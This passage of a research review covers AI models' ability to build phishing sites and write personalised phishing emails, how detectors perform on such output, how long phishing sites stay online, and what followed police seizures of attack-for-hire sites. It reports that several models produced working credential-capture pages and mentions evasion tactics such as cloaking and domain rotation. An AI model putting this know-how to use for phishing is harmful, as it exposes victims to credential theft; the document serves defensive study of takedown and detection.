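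Nine models produced a site that ran on all five attempts, and 16 never produced one. Among the nine, GPT-5.2-Codex took about 11 minutes and Gemini 3 Flash took about one. Where the researchers could log costs, the models that produced working sites cost between 2 cents and $1.70. Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral Medium 3 refused, although the older Claude Opus 4 produced a running site on every attempt.

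Some of the newer models were also much better at copying the site's appearance. On a scale that set the closest copy at 100%, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 92%, while most models outside the GPT family scored between 10% and 30%. The measure is crude because it compares screenshots pixel by pixel, so a small shift in layout can lower the score. The test also counted any site that ran without errors as a success. By that standard, 96.2% of the answers in the study by Ji and colleagues would have passed, even though more than half of those pages could not capture a password.

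### Automated email campaigns

In 2024, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested an automated phishing tool on 101 volunteers (*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, 2026). The tool searched the web for information about each person, wrote a personalised email and sent it. Of the people who received these AI emails, 54% clicked a link, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails. Each AI email cost about four cents, whereas researching and writing one by hand took about 34 minutes.

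The tie with the experts is uncertain because only 24 people received the expert emails. The true click rate for those emails could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. The volunteers had also signed up to receive targeted marketing emails and told the researchers their university and field, which made them easier to research and perhaps less suspicious.

A much larger trial found a smaller effect. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to about 7,700 staff at a university as part of its security training. They ran small open-weight models on their own hardware and started with only email addresses.

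| Type of email | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 24.2% |

AI did not improve the generic emails. It made personalised emails far cheaper, though they were less than half as effective as those people wrote. The researchers spent nearly 12 hours personalising 100 emails by hand. These emails got 24 clicks, or about one per half hour of work. The automated system produced 4,010 emails for about $120, or roughly 30 cents per click. At that rate, it could get 24 clicks for about $7.

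Staff with the most public information about them were the least likely to click, and the AI's emails to them used fewer specific details. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) likewise points out that a cheap message still has to fit the recipient's work and relationships to be believable.

Neither trial tested how quickly a campaign could recover from a takedown. Czybik and colleagues put their own server on the university's list of approved senders, so no spam filter could block its emails, and the links led to a training page instead of a fake login form.

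### Whether AI also makes detection cheaper

AI-generated pages often look alike, so a defender who recognises one might recognise many others. When Ji and colleagues grouped each model's near-identical screenshots of a brand, the largest groups contained 73% of all the pages, compared with 20% for the kits. Some of this similarity arose because the researchers sent each model hundreds of variations on the same request. The figure for kits is also misleadingly low because it counts each kit once. In practice, criminals put exact copies of a kit on many domains, and these are easier to match than pages that only look alike.

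Existing tools may miss AI-generated pages. Phishpedia, which looks for a brand's logo on a site that doesn't belong to the brand, caught only 15.5% of them, compared with 53.1% of the kits. That average includes thousands of poor pages from weak models. Phishpedia caught 67% of the pages from GPT-4.1, a higher share than for the kits. GPT-4.1 built the most working pages and often reproduced the logo. Llama 4 is more worrying, because 79% of its pages worked and Phishpedia caught only 20% of them.

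Other features may be harder for a phisher to remove. A fake Facebook login page usually has to mention Facebook and ask for a password, and it can't be at Facebook's real address. Heiding and colleagues describe PhishLLM, a detector that uses a language model's knowledge of which domains belong to which brands. It found six times as many new phishing pages as earlier tools. Ji and colleagues suggest combining brand names and login forms with signs of AI-written code, such as missing font settings, but they did not build or test such a detector.

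Most phishing kits have simple and highly predictable code, according to *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026). They will therefore remain relatively easy to find as long as criminals use them. If AI leads phishers to abandon kits, defenders could lose that advantage.

Detection of phishing emails depends heavily on which model writes them and which model checks them. Heiding and colleagues gave 363 phishing emails to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which flagged 97%, including every one that AI had written. GPT-4o flagged only 15% of the AI-written emails from their trial. In *SoK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared ten detectors and found that nine did worse on AI-written phishing than on human-written phishing. Detection rates also changed when they changed only the model that wrote the messages. On messages written by DeepSeek, one detector caught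 7.4% and another caught 87.8%. Chen and colleagues warn that their results don't show that AI-written phishing is always harder to detect, partly because the human and AI messages came from different datasets.

In the university trial, a commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails. Czybik and colleagues note that it could have caught many more by looking for the sender names they had reused. To avoid this, a phisher has to keep changing identities, which costs more than changing the text.

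False alarms can make detection expensive even if running the model is cheap. Claude wrongly flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails it saw, but with so small a sample, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 15%. Even a 1% rate would block 1,000 messages a day at an organisation that receives 100,000 legitimate ones. A mistaken takedown does more harm than a spam filter's mistake, because it takes a lawful site offline for everyone instead of hiding a message from one recipient. Hosts therefore have good reason to have a person review doubtful cases, and the cost of each review does not fall when phishers generate more pages.

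## How long phishing sites stay up

In the replacement model, hosts had to remove a cheap phishing site within minutes, or even seconds, to make it unprofitable. Real phishing sites usually last for hours or days, and published averages range from under four hours to more than eight days. The averages vary partly because the sites differ and partly because researchers timed them differently.

### How researchers time a site

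Researchers usually start from a feed, a constantly updated list of suspected phishing addresses. A program loads each address repeatedly until the fake page disappears. Moore and Clayton (2007), in *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, checked each site twice an hour and compared the page with the earlier copy. They counted a site as gone if the server reported that the page no longer existed. If the server didn't respond, they kept trying for at least 48 hours in case the fault was temporary.

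A site enters a feed only after somebody has noticed and reported it, so the measured lifetime leaves out the time before that. Moore, Clayton and Stern (2009), in *Temporal Correlations between Spam and Phishing Websites*, matched phishing sites to the spam emails that advertised them. They had both reports and spam data for 396 ordinary sites, meaning sites on hacked servers or free web hosts, that first appeared in the last week of September 2008. These sites lasted an average of 52 hours from the first report and 134 hours from the first spam email, assuming each site was already working when its first email went out.

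Some sites are already gone by the time the program first visits. Moore and Clayton left these out in 2007 because they couldn't tell a removed phishing site from a mistyped address. *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) counted them as lasting zero hours. The median lifetime was about 20 hours in the first study and zero in the second. The change in counting makes the two medians hard to compare, but it doesn't explain the whole difference, because the second study covered only attacks on two brands.

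Some sites are still online when a study ends, and leaving them out makes removal look faster than it was. The 2008 study gives an example from websites that hosted child sexual abuse images. Of 2,585 websites reported in 2007, 2,531 had removed the images at least once by April 2008, after an average of 562 hours. The other 54 had been online for at least 8,027 hours on average. Including them raises the mean to 719 hours, though they make up only 2% of the total. The median rises much less, from 264 to 288 hours. Even 719 hours is too low, because those 54 sites were still online.

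A phishing site can also hide from the crawler, the program that checks whether it is still up. People interviewed for *Taking Down Websites to Prevent Crime* (Hutchings, Clayton and Anderson, 2016) said that some sites show the fake page only to visitors from certain countries, or only the first time someone opens the link. A crawler that gets a blank page might record a takedown while victims still see a login form.

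A phishing site's server can keep running after its domain stops working, so "gone" can mean different things. *Dead Phish* describes a study that monitored the servers directly and could therefore follow sites after their domain records had disappeared. Internet providers also store copies of domain records, and Moore and Clayton noted that a suspended address could therefore still work for some customers for most of a day.

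### The first large measurements

Moore and Clayton took their 2007 data from PhishTank, a website where volunteers report phishing sites and vote on whether each report is correct. Over eight weeks they found 1,695 separate ordinary phishing sites that were still working when first checked. The mean lifetime was 62 hours and the median was 20 hours. Hosts or owners took 57% of the sites offline within a day of the report, but 28% lasted more than two days and one lasted over seventeen weeks.

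The lifetimes fit a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the lifetime follows a bell curve. If that curve has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then:

median = e^μ, and mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

Moore and Clayton estimated μ at 3.01 and σ at 1.47, which gives a median of about 20 hours and a mean of about 60. The mean is three times the median because a few very long lifetimes pull it up. On the fitted curve, the 28% of sites that lasted more than two days account for about 81% of the total time sites spent online.

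They suggest that this pattern happens because removal depends on several separate conditions. Somebody has to find the site, the host has to know what to do with a report, and the bank may need a working relationship with the local police. When several of these conditions aren't met, a site can stay up for weeks.

Moore and Clayton estimated the number of victims from visitor statistics that were publicly accessible on some hacked servers. Only 20 sites had usable daily figures. On the day a site was reported, an average of 21 people reached the page that thanked them for their details, and 15 did so the next day. In a few cases the stolen details were also public. Of 414 entries, 200 looked real and the rest were obvious fakes, many of them abuse aimed at the phisher. Halving the visitor numbers to account for the fakes gives about 18 victims for a site that goes offline within a day of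 being reported, and about 8 more for each further day.

A site with the average lifetime would therefore collect about 30 victims. Moore and Clayton later wrote this as a formula, in which L is the lifetime in hours after the report:

victims per site = 8.5 + 8.5 × L/24

Phishing sites had an average of 8.5 victims before anyone reported them, so even an instant response to the report would leave more than a quarter of the harm. These figures come from only twenty sites, and the average leaves out one site with incomplete data that drew more than 500 responses in a single day.

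Moore and Clayton first put the yearly losses from ordinary phishing of banks at $160 million, using an outside estimate of $572 per victim. In *An Empirical Analysis of Phishing Attack and Defense* (2008), they raised this to $460 million after comparing PhishTank with other feeds and finding that it listed only 35% of the sites. They had concluded in 2007 that even slow takedown reduces the damage from phishing, but that it was not fast enough to be the only defence.

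### A gang that replaced what it lost

About half of the addresses reported to PhishTank in early 2007 belonged to one group, the rock-phish gang. It kept as many as 20 fake bank sites on a hidden server and used hacked computers to relay visitors to it. If a host cleaned up one of those computers, the gang's domains switched to another. The domains lasted 95 hours on average, compared with 62 for ordinary phishing sites.

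Moore and Clayton compared the number of relay computers that disappeared each day with the number that the gang added. The correlation was 0.74, which suggests that the gang replaced the machines automatically. For domains it was only 0.34, and the gang kept buying new ones while the old ones still worked. Domains cost money and took more effort to obtain, so people probably chose and bought them by hand. In eight weeks the whole operation failed only once, when the servers that directed traffic for its domains all went down at once.

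The gang also varied its web addresses at almost no cost by putting a different number in each email's link. Between February and September 2007, volunteers sent PhishTank 120,662 reports of rock-phish addresses and then cast more than 550,000 votes on those reports, even though the addresses came from only 3,260 domains. A phisher who uses AI to vary whole pages could create the same duplicate work for any team that reviews reports one by one without first grouping them by domain or server.

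### A larger study in 2025

*7 Days Later* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) followed 286,237 phishing addresses over five months. The addresses came from the feed of the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body that collects reports from banks, security companies and internet providers. A crawler tried to load each address every 30 minutes and stopped after three failures in a row. After entering the feed, addresses lasted a mean of 54 hours and a median of 5.46 hours.

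| Brand imitated | Addresses | Mean lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 77,525 | 57 hours | 8.7 hours |
| USPS (US postal service) | 32,089 | 44 hours | 1.8 hours |
| AT&T | 9,811 | 41 hours | 9.4 hours |
| Instagram | 4,746 | 54 hours | 12.6 hours |
| DHL | 3,633 | 62 hours | 1.9 hours |
| All 1,654 brands | 286,237 | 54 hours | 5.5 hours |

The median is probably more reliable than the mean of 54 hours, which doesn't fit some of the paper's other figures. A site that lasts 54 hours should receive about 108 half-hourly visits, but the crawler averaged only 9.58 visits per address, enough to cover less than five hours. Lee and colleagues also report means of 56 hours for sites that Google flagged and 36 hours for sites that it didn't. The average of these, weighted by group size, is about 40 hours, not 54.

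The published lifetimes also exclude any time a site was up before APWG listed it. Lee and colleagues, citing Oest and colleagues, say this time is minimal. The spam data from 2008 suggest otherwise, since including them more than doubled the measured mean lifetime of ordinary sites. Reporting may have become faster since then, but the true lifetimes are probably still longer than the published ones.

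Lee and colleagues found that sites that changed their appearance more than 100 times had a median lifetime of 17 days, compared with 1.93 hours for those that changed once. They conclude that changing a page's appearance helps it avoid detection. That may be true, but sites that survive longer also have more time to change. A crawler that visits every half hour needs at least 50 hours to record 100 changes, so a site that disappears after two hours can never enter the group.

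### Google's warnings

Even when a phishing site stays online, a browser can warn people before they open it. Google Safe Browsing, the list behind the warnings in Chrome, Safari and Firefox, flagged 18.4% of the addresses in the study. It took 4.5 days on average to flag an address, but the median was 5.8 hours. OpenPhish, the best of the seven other lists, contained less than 6% of the addresses.

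Lee and colleagues report that 84% of phishing sites had gone offline before Google flagged them. Elsewhere, the paper seems to use the same figure for a weaker claim, that 84% had gone offline within 4.5 days, Google's average time to flag a site. The weaker claim fits the medians better. The median flagged site stayed up for 7.9 hours and the median flag came after 5.8 hours, so many flags must have come while the site still worked.

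Google didn't have access to the APWG feed, so the low figure shows how much one large defender missed that others already knew about. Sharing the feed might raise the figure quickly. Google was especially likely to miss addresses that redirected visitors to another page. In one Instagram campaign, the phishers changed the destination nine times in 24 hours.

### Takedown or abandonment

A phishing site that goes offline may not have been taken down. Its owner may have switched it off, let it lapse or moved to a new address. Lee and colleagues recorded the error their crawler received when each domain stopped working. In 67% of cases the domain no longer led to any server, in 27% the server returned a "page not found" error, and in 5% the server took too long to respond.

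The errors that Lee and colleagues call causes of takedown don't show who took a site down. A domain can stop working because a registrar suspended it or the phisher deleted its records. A page can be missing because the host deleted it, the owner of a hacked website cleaned it up, or the phisher removed the evidence. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that phishers took down some of the pages.

The short lives of fake USPS sites may be an example. Half were gone within 1.8 hours of entering the feed, which Lee and colleagues interpret as a fast, aggressive strategy by the attackers. Silent Push also observed text-message scammers rotating their domains frequently, which fits this interpretation. But the postal service or its contractors might instead have reported these sites quickly, and there is no way to tell from the data which explanation is right.

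A phisher who can put up a new site for a few cents has little reason to keep an old one after browsers and spam filters begin to block it. As replacement gets cheaper, average lifetimes would therefore fall even if hosts responded no faster than before, and a removal company could wrongly credit its own work for the drop.

### Sites that the removal firm didn't know about

Better evidence that takedown requests work comes from comparing sites that the company responsible for removal knew about with sites it had missed. The 2008 study of incentives made this comparison for one e-commerce company with two well-known brands. In January 2008, researchers found 395 imitations of those brands on free web hosts. The 240 that the company knew about lasted 4.3 hours on average, while the 155 it had missed lasted 114.7 hours. Among sites on hacked machines, the averages were 3.5 hours for those it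 knew about and about 104 hours for those it had missed.

Phishers probably abandon both kinds of site at similar rates, so most of the gap likely comes from the company's requests. Some of it may come from other differences between the sites. For instance, the sites that the company misses could use hosts that are slow to respond to anyone.

Many banks hire specialist firms to find and remove sites that imitate them. Moore and Clayton obtained two such firms' lists of phishing sites for the last three months of 2007 and checked whether each firm knew about the attacks on its clients. The first firm had 53 clients under attack, and 7,106 ordinary phishing sites imitated them.

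| What the first firm knew | Sites | Mean lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| It alone knew of the site | 2,267 | 13 hours |
| It learned of the site before others | 395 | 39 hours |
| Others learned of the site first | 2,225 | 51 hours |
| It never learned of the site | 2,219 | 112 hours |

The firm never learned of 31% of the sites it was supposed to remove. The second firm missed only about 5%, so missing this many wasn't inevitable. Moore and Clayton used their formula for victims to estimate that late or missing information accounted for $62 million of the $117 million that phishers put at risk among the first firm's clients in those three months. *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a summary on the Cambridge researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, puts the cost for the two firms together at $326 million a year.

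These estimates probably overstate what sharing would save. If the first firm removed a site within an hour, nobody else had much chance to find it, so the sites only that firm knew about were bound to look short-lived. The calculation assumes that every site the firm missed would have had roughly the same short lifetime, 13.9 hours, if the firm had known about it.

Moore and Clayton proposed that the firms share their lists, as antivirus companies had done with malware samples since the early 1990s. Eric Olson, a vice president at the removal firm Cyveillance, objected in a comment on the blog. He argued that finding phishing sites takes expensive technology and staff, and that a firm forced to give its findings to weaker competitors would stop investing or leave the market. Olson had a commercial interest in the outcome, but his objection is serious because the study measured only the benefit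 of sharing existing lists, not how many sites the firms would keep finding if they had to share them. Moore and Clayton pointed out that the banks would gain most from sharing and, as the paying customers, could insist on it.

### Who has a reason to act

Removal times also depend on whether anybody loses money or reputation while a site stays up. The 2008 study compared phishing with other illegal websites.

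| Kind of site | Who tried to remove it | Mean lifetime | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing on free web hosts, known to the brand owner | The brand owner | 4 hours | 0 hours |
| Fake escrow agents, which pretend to hold a buyer's money safely | Volunteers | 222 hours | 25 hours |
| Recruitment of "money mules" to move stolen funds | Mostly volunteers, at low priority | 308 hours | 188 hours |
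| Child sexual abuse images | Hotlines and police | 719 hours | 288 hours |
| Illegal pharmacies on hijacked machines | Almost nobody | 1,371 hours | 1,405 hours |

The pharmacies used fast-flux hosting, in which a domain points to a constantly changing set of hijacked computers. Phishing sites on the same kind of network lasted 96 hours on average, so the hosting method can't explain why the pharmacies lasted eight weeks. The seriousness of the crime didn't determine how fast a site came down either, since images of child abuse stayed up far longer than fake bank pages. Reports about those images often had to go through a hotline or police force in another country, while banks and their contractors wrote directly to the host.

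Two cases come close to an experiment because the criminals changed little between them except the company name. In October 2007, they recruited money mules through seven domains in the name of the Draper Investment Company, a real business. All seven went offline together after an average of 40 hours, apparently because the company had acted. Days later the same design appeared under the name of Cronos, a company that didn't exist. With no real company's reputation at stake, those sites lasted 214 hours on average.

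Moore and Clayton found that free web hosts removed phishing sites faster than ordinary hosts did, probably because an ordinary host risks upsetting a paying customer. Hosts also got faster with experience. Phishing sites began to appear on the Italian free host alice.it in April 2007, and it removed none until early May, but it acted much faster after that. Registrars for Hong Kong and Chinese domains also improved after their first month of abuse, which gives attackers a reason to keep looking for inexperienced hosts.

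Even a willing host may struggle with the workload. According to *Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime*, a survey of research, an average-sized host can easily receive thousands of reports a day, on everything from hacked servers to copyright. Several of the people Hutchings and colleagues interviewed said some hosts have little economic reason to respond at all.

### How people ask for a removal

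Hutchings and colleagues interviewed 24 people from 18 organisations, including removal firms, impersonated companies, hosts and UK police. Together they had taken part in about 1.3 million takedowns. Most takedowns begin with a notice, a request that the host is usually free to refuse.

The specialist firms get phishing sites removed faster by adapting each request to the company that receives it, whereas police forces usually send everyone their own standard form. One host wants a form filled in on its website, another wants an encrypted list of addresses, and a third expects a phone call in Mandarin. The firms automate much of this work and build relationships with the staff who handle reports.

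One police interviewee said registrars respond to about 80% of police requests by asking for a court order. If the host is abroad, a formal request for legal assistance can take three months, by which time almost any phishing site has served its purpose. Some police agencies had threatened companies that refused to cooperate, which made those companies more likely to insist on a court order next time.

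Hutchings and colleagues concluded that police were far less effective at takedown than commercial firms, and should either set up a specialist unit or pay a firm to do the work. Interviewees at the five removal firms reported about a million takedowns in total, while the six police interviewees reported 3,022. But these are the interviewees' own figures, and organisations count takedowns differently. Police also handle harder cases, such as criminal marketplaces, alongside arrests. The study didn't measure how quickly either group removed the same kind of site.

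Nearly all the interviewees, speaking before generative AI was widely available, described takedowns as "whack-a-mole", with new phishing sites appearing within minutes or hours, usually through an automated process. One removal firm said that 10% to 15% of phishing sites came back in the same place within a week, often because the owner of a hacked website had deleted the fake page without fixing the weakness that let the phisher in. One host avoided most of these repeat attacks by telling customers how to fix the problem and keeping their sites offline until they had. This measure is no less useful against AI-written pages.

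Fast takedowns can harm the owners of hacked websites, who are victims too. One removal firm estimated that about a fifth of hosts take down the entire site instead of only the fake pages. For a shop or a clinic, losing the whole site could do more damage than the phishing page did.

### Whether old phishing sites still do harm

Removing a site after a week helps only if people are still visiting it. Most people reach a phishing site through a message, so Moore and colleagues used their spam data to check whether phishers still advertised old sites. Among sites still online a week after the first report, 35% of ordinary sites and 75% of fast-flux sites were later advertised in new spam before they disappeared. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Temporal Correlations between Spam and Phishing Websites* (2009), a summary by the researchers, gives 75% for all phishing sites, but their paper gives that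 figure only for fast-flux sites.

Moore and colleagues concluded that removing old sites is worthwhile, but their figures on spam volume suggest that the benefit is modest. For ordinary sites, 81% of the spam went out between a day before and a day after the site was detected. Another 16% went out earlier, and 3% went out later. Late removal can still protect people who receive that 3% or who are slow to read their email. In the 2007 study, a fake PayPal page on the website of the Niger Water Basin Authority collected responses steadily for a month and a half.

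Choosing which sites to remove first may matter more. Fast-flux sites were rare, but on average they each generated about nine times as much spam as an ordinary site.

| Measure of the problem | Ordinary sites | Fast-flux sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 97% | 3% |
| Total time online | 68% | 32% |
| Amount of spam | 32% | 68% |

The last two rows cover only sites that also appeared in the spam data, which tended to miss small campaigns, so the true share of ordinary sites is probably somewhat higher in both rows.

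Phishers sent only 4% of the spam for ordinary sites, and almost none of the spam for fast-flux sites, after the sites were removed. This doesn't prove that the removals stopped the campaigns, because the phishers may have already finished or switched their emails to a new address.

### Whether shorter lifetimes meant fewer victims

The median lifetime of a phishing site fell from 20 hours in the 2007 study to 5.5 hours in the 2025 study, while the mean fell only from 62 hours to 54. Part of the fall in the median may come from differences in the studies' feeds and counting rules. If the figures are comparable, the effect of shorter lifetimes on victims depends on how quickly a site stops attracting people.

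If victims arrive at a steady rate, as in Moore and Clayton's formula, the number per site depends only on the mean lifetime and would fall by 9%, from about 30 to 28. If arrivals instead fade with a time constant of 24 hours, as in the replacement model, the early hours matter much more. The average site would then collect about 35% of its potential victims instead of 57%, a fall of nearly 40%, assuming the 2025 lifetimes are also lognormal.

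The second assumption is probably closer to the truth today. Oest and colleagues, cited by Lee and colleagues, found that an average phishing campaign lasted about 21 hours from its first victim's visit to its last. However, the Oest study covered attacks on a single organisation, and text messages may bring in victims faster than emails do.

A phisher could make up a 40% loss by launching about 1.6 times as many sites. The number of sites has probably grown by more than that. Moore and Clayton estimated that phishers set up 26,800 ordinary sites imitating banks in a year. The 2025 study found about 90,000 domains in five months, or about 217,000 a year, which is eight times as many. The two counts aren't directly comparable, since the later one includes every kind of brand and may come from a more complete feed, but only a very large error would bring the growth below 1.6 times.

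Lee and colleagues did not count victims, and more sites don't necessarily mean more victims. Abandonment also makes the estimated 40% fall harder to interpret. If a phisher drops a site because its messages have stopped bringing people in, the site's short life did not protect anyone.

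## What happened after attack-for-hire sites were seized

Phishers mostly find victims by sending messages, so a new address works about as well for them as the old one, but a booter, or attack-for-hire site, needs customers who know where to find it. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and about $20 buys unlimited attacks. Many customers are young people who want to kick an opponent out of an online game or disrupt an online school exam. An owner who loses only the domain can reopen at another address within hours. Owners could do this long before AI could write code, so the seizures are a good test of what a takedown achieves when a site costs almost nothing to replace.

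Many booters sell reflection attacks. The booter sends small requests to badly configured servers and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the servers send much larger replies to the victim. Researchers count these attacks with honeypots, machines that look like these servers but record the requests without flooding the victim.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

A simple comparison of attacks before and after a seizure can mislead, because attacks follow the school calendar and their number has grown over the years. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, instead fitted a model to weekly honeypot counts from June 2016 to April 2019. In simplified form, the model is:

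ln(expected attacks) = a + b × week + season + d × intervention

Here a sets the starting level, b is the weekly growth and "season" adjusts for the time of year. "Intervention" equals 1 in the weeks when a police action may have had an effect and 0 in other weeks. Setting it to 0 throughout gives an estimate of what would have happened without the action. The estimated effect of the action is e^d − 1. For the FBI's seizures in December 2018, d was −0.393, so attacks were about 32% lower than expected.

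The estimate depends on how accurately the model predicts attacks in a week without an intervention. Police often seize booters just before Christmas, when they expect more attacks on gamers, so the model needs data from some Christmases without an intervention for comparison. Collier and colleagues had none, because all three Christmases in their data fall in weeks when the model allows for the effect of a seizure, a court sentence or the closure of a forum section. If attacks normally dip at the end of December, the model could wrongly attribute part of that dip to police action.

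Other events can overlap with a seizure. Arrests, sentencings and leaks often come within weeks of each other, and companies also act against booters, as PayPal did when it closed their accounts in 2017.

Another problem is that honeypots record only some attacks. Collier and colleagues compared their honeypot counts with leaked records from Webstresser, once the largest booter. The honeypots had recorded 97% of its attacks that used three common methods, but only about a third of all its probable reflection attacks. Customers who switch to a method that the honeypots miss would therefore appear to have stopped attacking.

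The researchers also looked at the data before choosing which weeks to treat as interventions. They added an intervention wherever attacks fell well below the model's prediction, then matched it to a known event. Standard significance tests don't account for this kind of search, so they overstate the certainty of the results.

### How quickly the booters returned

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence. On 14 December 2022 the FBI, working with British and Dutch police, seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. On 5 May 2023 police seized 13 more domains, belonging to 11 booters. Some of the researchers had helped by testing and ranking booters before the seizures, and the team hosted the warning page that visitors to the seized domains saw.

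| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters that lost a domain | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
| Median return time | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Mean return time | 66 hours | 50 hours |
| Median time from registering a new domain to reopening | 8 hours | 2 hours |

The times cover only booters that returned on newly created domains, so they exclude eight domains that had existed for years before the operators reused them.

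All 11 booters seized in May came back, but nine of them had already lost a domain in December and returned, so police were mostly dealing with the most determined operators. The other 23 booters seized in December had stayed offline. The higher return rate in May therefore doesn't show that the second wave was a weaker deterrent.

In May, operators reopened faster after registering a domain but took longer overall to return. Some may have waited to see what the police would do next, as Vu and colleagues saw some operators do. The samples are too small for a reliable statistical comparison.

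Most of the new sites' addresses differed from the old ones only in the ending. Some operators already had spare domains, while others bought one after the seizure, often from a company outside the United States. The share of seized domains registered with US companies fell from 88% in the first wave to 69% in the second.

A short outage cost the operators little. Some extended customers' subscriptions by a day or more, and one free day is worth about 3% of a monthly fee.

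### Why the customers did not come back

The web-traffic company Similarweb estimated that the domains seized in the first wave had received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day before the seizures. Two weeks afterwards, the replacement domains received about 5,000 a day. Vu and colleagues describe this as a loss of 80–90%, although the rounded figures imply 75–80%.

The loss for a typical returning booter may have been smaller. The comparison appears to be between the traffic of all 48 booters and that of the 25 that came back, so it includes the customers of those that closed for good. If all 48 had been equally popular, the 25 would have had a combined 12,000 or so visits a day before the seizures, and a fall to 5,000 would be a loss of nearly 60%. Their popularity varied widely, so the actual loss could be higher or lower.

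The owner of a seized site can restore it alone by buying a new domain and connecting it to a server, but has to tell customers the new address to get them back. Customers who visited the old address saw a police notice. Operators announced new addresses in Telegram channels, but not every customer followed those. The researchers had registered accounts with attack-for-hire sites and never received an email about a new domain. The operators of a major site that listed working attack-for-hire sites also shut it down after the first wave of seizures.

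The police page recorded visits from 653,107 IP addresses, and three-quarters of these visited only one of the seized domains. Many customers may therefore have known of just one booter. The other quarter visited at least two, so some people looked for an alternative and found that police had seized it too.

Customers who found the new site often had to register again, because many operators had erased their records to protect themselves. They also had to trust that the police weren't running the site. These customers were probably easy to frighten, since only about 2% of visits to the police page came through a public proxy or VPN, which hide a visitor's address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor.

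Large booters (attack-for-hire sites) sell capacity to smaller ones, whose software sends orders to the supplier's domain. These orders fell by about 80% within a week of the seizures, but some programs kept sending them to the seized domains for months.

### How far attacks fell

When a booter loses customers, victims benefit only if those customers stop attacking. Vu and colleagues checked this with four sources of attack data from July 2021 to June 2023: two honeypot networks, Hopscotch and AmpPot; Netscout, a company that protects networks against such attacks; and the running totals that booters publish to attract customers.

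Reflection attacks use an internet protocol called UDP, so an effect on booters would most likely appear as a fall in UDP attacks. TCP, another protocol, is more common in attacks from other sources. The percentages below are calculated from the models' coefficients using the formula above.

| Source | Weekly attacks before and after the first wave | Change from the model's expectation, December 2022 | Same measure, Christmas 2021 (no seizures) |
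|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | 45,000 → 25,000 | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot | 80,000 → 40,000 | −43% | +24% (not significant) |
| Netscout, UDP attacks | 100,000 → 70,000 | −16% | −18% |
| Netscout, TCP attacks | 300,000 → 240,000 | −1% (not significant) | −20% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million → 45 million | −13% | −9% (not significant) |

According to Vu and colleagues, the first wave cut global attacks by 20–40% for at most about six weeks. These estimates are highly uncertain. For Hopscotch, the data are consistent with any fall between 3% and 62%.

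Christmas 2021 is a serious problem for this estimate because attacks also fell then, without any seizures. The fall was almost as large as the one a year later in the Hopscotch data, and slightly larger in Netscout's UDP data. Some of the fall in December 2022 was therefore probably seasonal, and Vu and colleagues treat their estimate as an upper bound. The model can't separate the effect of the seizures from the seasonal effect well, because it covers only two Christmases and treats both as special events.

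There are still good reasons to think the seizures had some effect. All four sources showed a significant fall in 2022, but only two did in 2021. In Netscout's data, the 2022 fall was limited to UDP attacks, the kind booters are known for, whereas both kinds fell in 2021.

By February 2023 the number of attacks had recovered, and Hopscotch recorded more than before the seizures. The second wave of seizures, in May, had no significant effect in any of the sources. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks, survived both waves without growing much. Most of the recovery came from small new booters, which customers of the seized sites could apparently find within a few weeks.

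The researchers see some value even in a short interruption. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, their summary of the study, notes that six weeks can cover the Christmas holidays, when booters are often busy. On this view, police should repeat seizures and time them for when they expect the most attacks. Police seized another 27 booters in December 2024, but the study's attack data end well before then.

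### Decoy sites and fear of arrest

Ahead of the first wave of seizures, the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) set up several fake booters. They looked like ordinary attack-for-hire sites but warned users who registered that the attacks were illegal. Police also visited a small number of those users.

The decoys received 7,001 visits in the two months around the first wave. They peaked on 30 December with 1,234 visits, about a third as many as all the seized and returned domains combined. Interest faded after about a week. Because the decoys ran at the same time as the seizures, nobody can tell how many attacks the decoys prevented.

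The NCA's disclosure in March 2023 that the decoys existed may have mattered more than the visits. It gave anyone looking for a booter reason to wonder whether the police were running it. Even an operator who can copy a website in minutes can't easily prove to a stranger that the site is genuine.

To see whether attitudes had changed, Vu and colleagues studied 1,704 posts on HackForums, a large hacking forum, and 34,438 messages from booters' Telegram channels. In the seized booters' channels, weekly messages fell from about 1,000 to 300 over two months, and customers replied about half as often. Some HackForums users warned others about the decoys. More users talked about the risk of arrest than in a similar study five years earlier, and fewer argued that booters were legal.

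Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Most of the rise in posts about the FBI was unrelated to the seizures, and many posts about the NCA were replies to the agency's own messages. Opinion could also have shifted at any time in those five years, during which police made many other arrests.

Only two of the 23 operators who didn't return after the first wave announced that they were leaving. They offered their domains and code for sale or looked for freelance programming work. The others disappeared quietly, and some may have opened a new booter under a name that the researchers didn't connect with the old one. Several booters had also closed voluntarily in the weeks before the seizures.

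### Two accounts of the 2018 seizures

Four years earlier, on 19 December 2018, the FBI had announced the seizure of 15 booter domains and three arrests. Two research teams studied the results and reached different conclusions.

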